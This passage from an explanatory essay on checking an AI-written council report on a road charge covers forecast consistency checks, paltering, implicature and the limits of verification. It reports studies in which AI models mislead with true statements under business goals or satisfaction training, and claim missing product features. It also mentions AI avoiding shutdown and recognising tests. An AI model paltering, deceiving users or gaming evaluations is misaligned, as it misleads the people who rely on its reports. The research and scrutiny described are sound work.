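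The council can avoid some of this by giving the forecast to the auditor in a sealed file and publishing only the file's hash, which would change if anyone altered the forecast. But the councillors who vote on the charge need to see the forecast, and if they reject the charge because the forecast is gloomy, nobody will find out whether it was right.

### Policies that nobody has tried

A forecast of what a rejected policy would have done can't be checked, because the policy was never adopted. Even when a policy is adopted, the result may not show what the policy caused. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. It might be worse because a bad economy helped them win. Similarly, if tram lines open in the same year as a road charge starts, it may be unclear which of them caused the result.

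Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A council can't rerun its decisions this way, but it can test the report's assumptions in other cases. If the report's verdict depends on how strongly drivers respond to costs, the AI should also be able to predict what will happen when the council raises parking fees in April, or when another city starts its own charge.

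### When the decision cannot wait

The council votes next month, but the forecast covers a year. As a compromise, the council could approve a trial that ends automatically unless renewed, and state in the decision what result would justify renewal. This does not work for a tunnel, which can't be built on a trial basis, or for effects too distant or too small to observe.

Early signs may settle less of a disagreement than people hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project with 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One group's final median estimate was 20% and the other's was 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that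 AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

Instead of waiting, the council could look at how the AI's other forecasts turned out. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test the Institute runs. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. It also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown. A newer contest avoids the first objection by using current human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be significant.

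The second objection matters more to the council, because no market sets a price for its road charge. A forecaster with a good general record may also be weak on particular kinds of question. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster but might suddenly change course, as in epidemics and financial bubbles. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so it gave little guidance about whose views on those risks to believe.

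### Looking for contradictions

Some mistakes show up before the outcome is known. Suppose the council asks the AI in two separate sessions for the chance that traffic will fall by at least 10% and the chance that it won't. The AI answers 70% and 45%. These add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one answer is wrong. Someone who sold a bet on each outcome at the AI's odds, with each winning bet paying £1, would take in £1.15 and pay out £1 whatever happened, for a certain profit of 15p.

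Fluri and colleagues proposed such consistency checks in 2023 as a way to test AI systems whose answers people can't judge. They asked GPT-4 about future events and checked, for example, whether its answers changed when they reworded a question. In 10.9% of pairs, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, 58.8% of the answers were strongly inconsistent. Even Leela, a chess program that plays far better than any human, sometimes drastically changed its estimate of a player's winning chances when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board in ways that made no difference to the game.

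Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten checks and measured inconsistency on all of them by a bettor's guaranteed profit. They compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on two sets of questions. The correlations varied greatly between checks. One check on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71, while the simple check on opposites had 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

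Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. By betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities, a bettor could guarantee a profit per unit staked of about 0.002 against the most consistent model and 0.2 against the least. Telling the most consistent model that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its answers significantly less consistent. When they asked that model all 14 questions together, its inconsistency almost vanished. Consistent probabilities in a single report are therefore weak evidence of careful forecasting, and the council should ask its questions in separate sessions.

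The council can take some of the questions from the report's forecast. A normal distribution centred on 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points implies an 84% chance of a fall of at least 10%, and a 50% chance of a fall of at least 15%. If the AI is asked afresh with the same evidence and gives a 60% chance of a fall of at least 10%, the council should ask the AI which figure it stands by.

### Why consistent forecasts can be false

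Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. Andrews and Sarkar note that someone certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also consistent. Neither the consultant's forecast nor the report's contradicts itself, although their central figures differ by a factor of three.

Removing contradictions can make forecasts worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of repairing the forecasts of an AI system based on GPT-5.1. One method, which asked a language model to reconcile the forecasts, removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, raising their Brier score by 4%. The paper's own method, which trained a small model to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and the Brier score by 9%. Without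 the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only about 3%, which suggests that much of the gain came from weighing the evidence again rather than from making the numbers agree.

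## Looking for true statements that mislead

The council could finish the road-charge report believing something false even if every statement in it is true, the regression gives the same result when the statistician reruns it, and the forecasts don't contradict each other. Readers draw conclusions from what an author leaves out, which figures the author compares and what comes first. Checking the statements one by one doesn't test those conclusions.

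*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". Suppose a used car has broken down twice this year, and a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. A seller who replies that the car started perfectly last week in freezing weather is paltering, whereas answering "never" would be a lie.

### Four true sentences

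Imagine that the report's summary contains the four sentences below, where Norbridge is an invented city that already has a road charge.

| Sentence in the summary | What a reader would probably conclude | What the full record shows |
|---|---|---|
| "In Norbridge, 30% fewer cars entered the centre in the month after the charge began than in the month before." | The charge cut traffic by almost a third | The charge began on 1 August, when many people were on holiday. Traffic was 6% lower than in the previous August |
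| "Bus journeys into the centre rose by 20%." | The charge moved drivers onto buses | Norbridge halved its bus fares in the same month |
| "No shop that answered the city's survey reported losing trade." | The charge did not hurt shops | Nine of 140 shops answered |
| "Some commuters here would lose more than they gain." | Most commuters would not lose | The share in the report's own appendix is 80% |

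A clerk who checked these four sentences against their sources would have to mark them all "supported". The traffic figure misleads because it compares August with July, which is the wrong baseline. The sentences about buses and shops mislead by omission. The order and emphasis also mislead, because three encouraging sentences about Norbridge come before the only bad news, which is also the only sentence about the council's own city.

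Checking each sentence more rigorously wouldn't catch true statements that mislead. An AI can also mislead with a correctly run regression, by reporting the most convenient of 240 specifications, or with a valid formal proof whose definitions readers will misunderstand.

### What readers infer beyond the words

The sentence about commuters misleads through implicature, which is what a reader reasonably infers beyond the literal meaning of the words. The philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the term, argued that people normally assume a speaker is cooperating by being relevant and giving as much information as they need. In Grice's best-known example, a professor writes a recommendation letter for a student seeking a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. Readers will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, although the letter contains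 no criticism.

When an answer says that "some" commuters would lose, readers take this to mean "not most", because an author who knew that 80% would lose could easily have written "most". Readers are being reasonable, since communication would be very slow if nobody could rely on such inferences.

Grice also offered a test for telling an implicature from a claim. An author can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "Some commuters would lose more than they gain, and in fact most would." Adding "and in fact none would" instead would contradict the claim that some would.

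Splitting an argument into sub-claims leaves out anything the argument implies but doesn't state, because a faithful split adds nothing to the original sentences. The clerk should also list what a typical reader would conclude from each passage, and check those conclusions as if the author had stated them.

### How well paltering works on people

Rogers and colleagues tested paltering in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students played the owner of a piece of land worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but over $60 million for commercial development. Each negotiated with a buyer the researchers had trained, and asked whether the buyer planned commercial development. All the buyers planned it. Some admitted it, some lied, and some paltered with true statements such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

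| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, as rated once sellers knew the truth (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked almost as well as the lie, and the differences between them in the table could be due to chance. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally, so their trust didn't help them detect the deception. Sellers asked directly about the buyer's plans but accepted an answer about the buyer's past. The experiment was small and the buyers followed a script, but the direct question still protected strikingly few sellers.

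People also seem more willing to palter than to lie. In an online experiment with 550 people, participants imagined selling a faulty car and could earn a $1 bonus if it sold. When they had to choose between telling the truth and paltering, 71% misled the buyer, compared with 55% when the choice was between telling the truth and lying, even though lying gave them a better chance of the bonus. In a survey of 184 executives, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied.

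The survey deserves less weight than the experiments. Harvard later concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other studies, which Gino denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the other four authors say that Gino helped collect data for the survey but not for the paper's other studies, and the fourth doesn't know.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

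In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the national effect of misleading news. They measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19, and had other people rate the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. They then used machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and weighted each by how many of the roughly 233 million American users had seen it. Allen (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, reports that the experiments had 18,725 participants in total.

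CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, summarises the paper's main results in its news report *Study*. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged content that suggested vaccines were harmful lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Flagged links had a larger effect per view, but they received only 0.3% of all views. One *Chicago Tribune* headline that reached more than 50 million users began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". Readers could easily infer that the vaccine had killed the doctor, although the headline did not claim this.

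These figures show the effect of unflagged stories, some of which may be false because fact-checkers missed them. They are also projections of what people intended to do, not counts of missed vaccinations. But the difference is so large that it would probably remain even if the figures contained substantial errors. MIT Sloan (2024) attributes it to how many more people saw the unflagged stories. A council therefore has reason to look for misleading impressions first in the report's summary, because far more people will read it than the appendix.

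### What AI systems do when someone gives them a goal

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether AI models mislead with true statements when they work for an organisation with something to sell. They wrote 160 scenarios, such as a family choosing health insurance, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. A model summarised the six facts twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that gave it a role and an ordinary business goal, such as increasing enrolment in the plan. Neither set of instructions asked it to deceive anyone.

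The 12 model set-ups tested, from the GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, rarely dropped facts. When given a goal, they still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% without one. They changed the presentation much more. Favourable facts moved earlier relative to unfavourable ones in all 12 set-ups, and the shift was significant in 11. On average, the chance that a given favourable fact came before a given unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points.

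The wording also became more favourable in every set-up. An AI judge scored each mention of a fact as 1 if the wording helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it hurt, and the average score rose by 0.20. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most outside doctors became an "emergency safety net".

The low omission rate is slightly less reassuring than it looks. The share of summaries that left out at least one of the six facts rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The researchers also gave the models all the relevant facts, whereas an AI that writes a road-charge report chooses which facts to look for, so it has many more opportunities to leave something out.

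The distortion scores seem to reflect something readers notice, at least in extreme cases. Two people who could see all six facts compared the neutral and goal-driven summaries in the 25 pairs with the highest scores and the 25 with the lowest. They judged the goal-driven summary more misleading 56% of the time in the high-scoring pairs and 14% of the time in the low-scoring ones.

Distortion was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering did not consistently distort less. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that an ordinary goal was enough to cause distortion. A council should therefore ask to see the AI's instructions, including any that the supplier added.

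### Training that rewards pleasing answers

An AI may also mislead with true statements because of how its developers trained it, even if its instructions contain no such goal. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people rate an answer before they discover its consequences, they may rate a comforting half-truth above an unwelcome fact.

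*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for users' immediate satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants in 1,200 scenarios. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, but paltering (misleading people with true statements) increased by 57.8%. Each instance of paltering also did more harm. The loss associated with it grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of how much users benefited from their choices, while the loss from unverified claims barely changed.

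The training also produced plain falsehoods, which a fact-check would catch. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, the rate at which it claimed the product had that feature rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after.

The models were small, and the training rewarded satisfaction more directly than a careful developer would. On two other sets of questions, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%. An AI judge labelled the answers, and people given the same task often disagreed about which ones were misleading.

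### Trying to spot it by reading

A council could ask a second AI to read the report and point out misleading passages. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this with real company reports. It used 294 passages, all misleading, from companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had pursued over their accounts. In one task, the models judged whether a passage was misleading from its text alone. In another, with 34 cases, they also had the original and corrected figures, and judged whether management's explanation for its results was misleading.

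| Model | Flagged from the text alone | Flagged with the corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.8% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 24.5% | 97.1% |

No model did better from the text alone than the Qwen model. The contrast between the two tasks exaggerates how much the figures helped, because the tasks asked different questions and neither included honest examples. A model that called everything misleading would have scored 100% on both, so the high scores don't show good judgement. The low scores are easier to interpret, because a company that books sales too early can describe its growth in ordinary language, and a reader who has only that description has nothing to object to. Anyone who looks for paltering in the road-charge report should therefore have the underlying records as well as the text.

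### Asking for the missing fact

The simplest countermeasure is to ask the AI which fact missing from the summary would most change a reader's view of the charge. In the Norbridge example, a candid answer would be that 80% of commuters would lose. The clerk can check that figure in the appendix, and councillors can tell whether it changes their minds.

Asking matters because people often don't volunteer bad news. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on selling a computer with a faulty hard drive, in which buyers who didn't ask direct questions never heard about the fault. But the land sale shows that a question can also get a true but misleading answer, so the council should insist on an answer in the terms of the question. If it asks "Would more than half of car commuters lose, yes or no?", the AI can't just answer "some". To mislead the council, it would then have to state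 a falsehood, which the clerk can catch.

The weakness is that an AI can offer a harmless fact as its most damaging one. The council could ask several systems with the same records and compare their answers, although the systems may all overlook the same fact.

Asking for a fair summary also helps. Giannouris and colleagues told two small models, which also had a business goal, not to soften, amplify or omit any fact. This instruction cut the shift towards favourable wording by almost two-thirds in both models. Some distortion remained, and the instruction offers little protection against a supplier who can remove it.

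### Having another system write the opposing case

The council could ask a second AI to argue against the charge using the same facts. If the second AI receives only the four sentences about Norbridge, it can put the commuters first and point out that one month is a short period, but it won't have the information about the holidays, the bus fares or the 80%. It could use all of these if it had the full record, so the council should give it the sources and data as well as the report.

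A model with the goal of defeating the charge will presumably rearrange and reword facts too, as the *JANUS* models did for their goals, and could make a good policy look doubtful. The exercise is most useful for finding facts that one side stresses and the other omits, which the clerk can then look up. Readers can't find the truth by taking the midpoint between two slanted accounts. Both sides may also leave out a fact that suits neither, such as evidence that a cheaper policy would work better than either the charge or doing nothing.

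### Comparing readers' beliefs with the record

A more direct test is to ask readers what they now believe. The council could give the summary to 20 residents and ask whether most commuters would gain or lose. It should put the same question to 20 people who haven't read the summary, because some readers will have been wrong before reading it. Suppose 17 of the readers say that most commuters would gain, compared with 8 of the others. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the summary has probably created a false belief, whatever its author intended.

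The test works only for questions somebody thinks to ask, so a sensible first step is to ask readers what they learned, in their own words, and then compare each common answer with the record.

An AI may be able to do part of this more cheaply. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) measures how misleading a message is by the gap between what readers are likely to conclude and what the evidence supports. In one example, a post gave accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. Readers would probably credit or blame the presidents' policies, but the post gave too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Yi found that five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could often work out readers' likely conclusions from the claim and a little context. They were much worse at identifying how a message misled, particularly when it left something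 out.

### The half-truth rule

Authors might take more care if they were responsible for the overall impression and not just for each sentence. US securities law imposes this responsibility to some extent. The SEC's Rule 10b-5(b) forbids companies to misstate a material fact or to leave out one that readers need in order not to be misled by what the company did say. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture.

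The Supreme Court confirmed unanimously in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the rule covers half-truths but not silence. Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, among other products. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020, which threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing that another SEC regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

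The Court held that private parties can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company said misleading, even if the company had a duty to disclose the missing information. The opinion compares a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. The Court left lower courts to decide whether any of Macquarie's statements were half-truths. The SEC can still punish companies that withhold required information, and a separate law lets investors sue over required facts missing from the documents companies file when they first offer securities to the public.

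A council could write a similar rule into its contract with the supplier of the AI report. The sentence about "some commuters" would break this rule, because the 80% figure changes what a reasonable reader would understand from those words. But a half-truth rule would not apply if shops had lost a third of their trade and the report never mentioned shops. The contract should therefore also list subjects the report must cover, including who would lose from the charge.

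The standard should be what a reasonable reader would believe, not what the author intended. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 have to prove intent or at least recklessness, and either would be very hard to prove about an AI. The supplier should also have to put the most important facts in the summary. Otherwise it could protect itself by adding thousands of minor disclosures that nobody would read.

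Liability has the drawback that it works only after somebody finds the missing fact, which may be long after the council has voted.

### Why nobody can check that a report is complete

To confirm that a report omits nothing important, the clerk would have to check that every fact left out of it is unimportant, and there is no list of those facts.

The clerk also can't stop after finding the most obvious omissions, because each new fact can reverse the conclusion. A fall in traffic after a charge begins is evidence that the charge works. If a tram line opened in the same month, that evidence is much weaker. If the tram then broke down and carried almost nobody, the evidence is strong again. Unlike a valid mathematical proof, which no further fact can make invalid, an argument about policy could always be affected by the next fact.

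Readers can check whether a report is complete if someone first lists what it must cover. Giannouris and colleagues could count omissions because each scenario had exactly six facts. The council can do the same by using the subjects in its contract as the list, or by requiring results for all 11 cities that charge drivers instead of just Norbridge. This check shows whether the report covers everything on the list, but the list itself may have gaps.

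Other people's work can suggest what to add. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a news article with articles on related topics from the previous few days and looks for information the article left out. Adding this comparison improved misinformation detection by about five percentage points on average, but it can't find a fact that nobody has published. Before the vote, the council could publish the report with its data and ask bus drivers, shopkeepers and opponents of the charge what is missing, since some of them will know things that aren't in any document.

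## Questions that resist every check

Even if publishing the report leads bus drivers, shopkeepers and opponents of the charge to supply every missing fact, and the clerk confirms them all, the council still won't know whether the charge is fair. No source, rerun, proof or traffic count will settle that. Other policy questions can't be settled by checking for quite different reasons, and the reason determines how far evidence can narrow the answer.

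### Eight billion mice

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for factual questions that people can state in the language of science but that science can't answer. One of his examples was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations.

A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the rate at which mutations appear in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirem, about a two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half a percent. That is close to the average of 170 millirem a year that American rules at the time allowed for groups of people living near a nuclear plant. According to Weinberg, testing directly for an increase that small would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence, a very weak standard.

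The numbers are so large because chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of animals, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. If researchers raised the dose to five rem, roughly what a woman might receive over her childbearing years, they would need only about 10 million mice. But they would have to assume that one large dose does the same harm as many small ones, and they would still have to infer the effect on people from the effect on mice.

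Experts who can't run the decisive test may disagree for decades. *The New Radiobiology* (Ulsh, 2012) describes two expert reviews of the evidence on low doses of radiation, both from 2005. The US National Research Council concluded that the evidence was consistent with harm in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. The French academies of science and medicine concluded the opposite.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal *Minerva* with the same title as Weinberg's paper, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it can't answer yet. The question about mice could belong to the second group, since a method that detected many more mutations in each mouse would need far fewer mice. But no improvement in measurement would settle how much risk a government should accept in exchange for cheap electricity.

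### Six kinds of question

Some questions concern a single event that can't be compared to anything else. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had to predict what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would do. Archives can show what Khrushchev did and some of what he was thinking, but nobody can find out how he would have responded to an air strike instead of a blockade.

Some outcomes are too distant to check. US rules for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada set limits, lasting a million years, on the radiation that people nearby may receive. Engineers can measure how fast a container corrodes over ten years, but they have to extrapolate the rest.

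Other effects are too small or too rare to measure. Besides the mice, Weinberg discussed reactor accidents, whose probability engineers put at around one in 10 million per reactor per year. If that figure were right, 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would have one accident on average, and a 37% chance of having none. Engineers can calculate the figure from the failure rates of individual parts, but they can't prove that they have thought of every way a reactor could fail.

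Some questions are hard to check because they depend on a disputed concept, such as fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had wrongly marked black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that means the same chance of reoffending in each group can't also make both kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed reoffenders, equally often in each. Both sides could agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether the score was fair.

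Even people who agree on what the words mean may weigh values differently. Weinberg's example was the supersonic passenger plane that the United States was considering around 1970. He thought the evidence was clear that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. Science could then only partly answer whether the plane's exhaust would thin the ozone layer. Whether to build the plane, given its cost and the other uses for the money, was a question of values. One policy can raise several kinds of question, and the clerk needs to separate them before deciding what is left.

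Finally, some answers can prove right or wrong because of how people react to them. In September 2007 savers learned that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and queued to withdraw their money. The run stopped only after the government guaranteed their deposits. An analyst who had publicly called the bank safe or unsafe might have changed the outcome.

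The ratings in the table apply to what remains of each question after the clerk has split off the ordinary facts and checked them. "Full" means a check can settle what remains, "partial" means it can narrow the range of defensible answers, and "none" means it can do neither. The last row is an ordinary forecast, for comparison.

| Question | Sources | Rerun | Alternative analyses | Proof | Prediction |
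|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single event: how would Khrushchev have answered an air strike? | Partial | None | None | None | None |
| Distant outcome: will buried waste leak in 100,000 years? | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Tiny effect: does 150 millirem cause mutations? | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Disputed concept: is the reoffending score fair? | None | None | Partial | Partial | None |
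| Weighing of values: is the plane worth building? | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| Reactions: will savers stay calm if told the bank is safe? | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial |
| Ordinary forecast: will traffic fall by at least 10% within a year? | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Full |

These marks are judgements and may not hold in a particular case. Alternative analyses help with five of the six difficult kinds because they can show how much the answer depends on a choice nobody can verify, such as how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. Proof helps with the reoffending score only by showing that two standards conflict, and can't show which to prefer.

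### Planning problems with no final test

Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, argued more broadly in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that most public policy problems are "wicked", unlike "tame" problems such as solving an equation or winning at chess. Planners never reach a point where they know they have succeeded, as a chess player does, because a policy's effects continue for years and later ones may outweigh the early benefits. A road charge could reduce traffic in its first year but, over twenty years, push employers to the edge of the city.

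Rittel and Webber also argued that planners can't experiment freely. A city can't build a motorway as a trial and then easily undo it, because by then people have moved house and businesses have closed. There is also no neutral description of the problem to start from. A charge looks like the answer if the council thinks its problem is too many cars, but if it thinks the problem is too few buses, the report has answered the wrong question, and none of the clerk's checks would reveal this.

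The argument is strongest when applied to a policy's total consequences. It doesn't justify dismissing all checks, since Stockholm switched its congestion charge on and off and counted the cars. The council can test whether traffic falls in the first year, even though it will never have a complete account of the charge's effects on the city.

### How well judgements agree

Where no check is available, people have to rely on judgement, so it matters how often careful people agree. Some evidence comes from a 2018 study by the political scientist Chloe Lim, who compared verdicts by PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements that both had rated. Their verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between.

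Sian Lee and colleagues got a more reassuring result in 2023. They compared 749 matching claims from PolitiFact and Snopes and found only one conflicting verdict, after allowing for minor differences in ratings. That allowance probably explains much of the contrast. Fact-checkers seldom disagree about whether a claim is basically true, but to choose between "half true" and "mostly false" they must also judge how much missing context matters, and there is no agreed test for that.

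In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied the harder problem of judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the only standard was what experienced researchers preferred. Ten of them scored 135 AI-written proposals, first alone and then again after discussing them in pairs.

At first, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those outside the discussion 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues kept just the judgements that researchers still felt strongly confident about after discussion, fewer than a fifth of the total. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and limited how often any one proposal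 could appear. They estimate that experts agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs, but these are the clearest cases, so the figure doesn't describe expert judgement in general.

Judging from the recorded discussions, some of the disagreement seems to have been avoidable. About 17% of disagreements arose because somebody misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which the research itself might settle. In 21% of cases the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, a difference that no experiment would resolve.

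The AI models did worse than the experts. Fable 5, the best of them, matched the experts' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the lowest score was about 41%. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 independent pairs, but these pairs are not fully independent because they reuse the same 50 proposals. Fable 5 was only narrowly above that range, and no other model clearly differed from chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 scored only 48% when set to reason briefly, but longer reasoning did not consistently help the four other models tested this way.

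These scores measure agreement with a small group of researchers, not whether the preferred research would succeed. A model with better judgement than the experts could get a low score, and nobody could distinguish it from a model with worse judgement without doing the research.

When researchers can measure the outcome, AI does much better. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human attempts, although the margin of error was wide. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

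An AI's verdict on such matters may also be unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) found that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. A council that asks an AI whether the charge is fair should therefore ask several times, in different words. It should not rely on any of the answers if they differ, and agreement between them may only reflect a shared bias.

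### Does trust carry over?

An AI that has passed hundreds of checks might seem to deserve some trust on questions that nobody can check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a careful version of this idea in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025). He writes about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, but the argument applies more widely.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can evaluate some with a single number, some with experiments, and some, which he calls conceptual research, only by thinking and arguing. He gives philosophy, futurism and some political debates as examples of conceptual research, and thinks people have a weak record of evaluating it. But people can also evaluate work by examining the process that produced it. A reader who can't judge a textbook on string theory may still have good reason to trust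 the professors who wrote it.

Carlsmith thinks AI could do a great deal of experimental research on that process, and that people could check the experiments. The experiments could cover how an AI's behaviour on questions with known answers carries over to other questions, what happens inside the system when it answers, and which aids help people judge difficult work (debate is one candidate). The results would give people better grounds for trusting conceptual work they can't test directly. Carlsmith accepts that nobody knows how far these methods will go, and that an AI deliberately misleading people could corrupt the evidence.

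Progress on the checkable part has been quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten significantly. Anthropic warns that such evaluations are only proxies for a model's real-world behavior, and that the researchers did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training.

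Critics reply that success on checkable tasks may not carry over to other questions. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be one of two kinds. Both kinds get 98% of checkable claims right. On other questions, one kind is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The council could confirm all 400 statements in the road-charge report, and the two kinds would still be equally likely, because both are equally accurate on claims that people can check.

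To tell them apart, the council needs questions that look uncheckable to the AI but have answers that somebody knows. It could use the unpublished results of policy trials in other cities, for example. If the AI got 18 out of 20 right, the evidence would favour the better kind by

(0.9/0.6)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.4)² ≈ 92 to 1.

Carlsmith's argument needs this sort of experiment, which could justify relying on an AI's judgement about a distant or one-off event. The experiment would be less convincing if the AI could recognise the test, or if the trial outcomes were much easier to predict than the real one.

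Another objection is that measuring something accurately doesn't show that it was the right thing to measure. A city could count car entries accurately for years without noticing that delays, which are what residents complain about, had not changed. Once somebody points this out, the city can measure delays, but it is harder to know whether it has overlooked anything else. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) supports automating more of the measurable tasks, which would free people to work on the rest, but adds that they would still have to decide which numbers were worth improving.

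Carlsmith's approach is promising for questions that have an answer nobody can reach yet. It helps much less with fairness, because there is no set of policies whose true fairness is already known. Researchers could test whether an AI accurately describes the consequences of each standard of fairness, or whether it applies one standard consistently, but neither test would show which standard is right.

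### Writing down what is left

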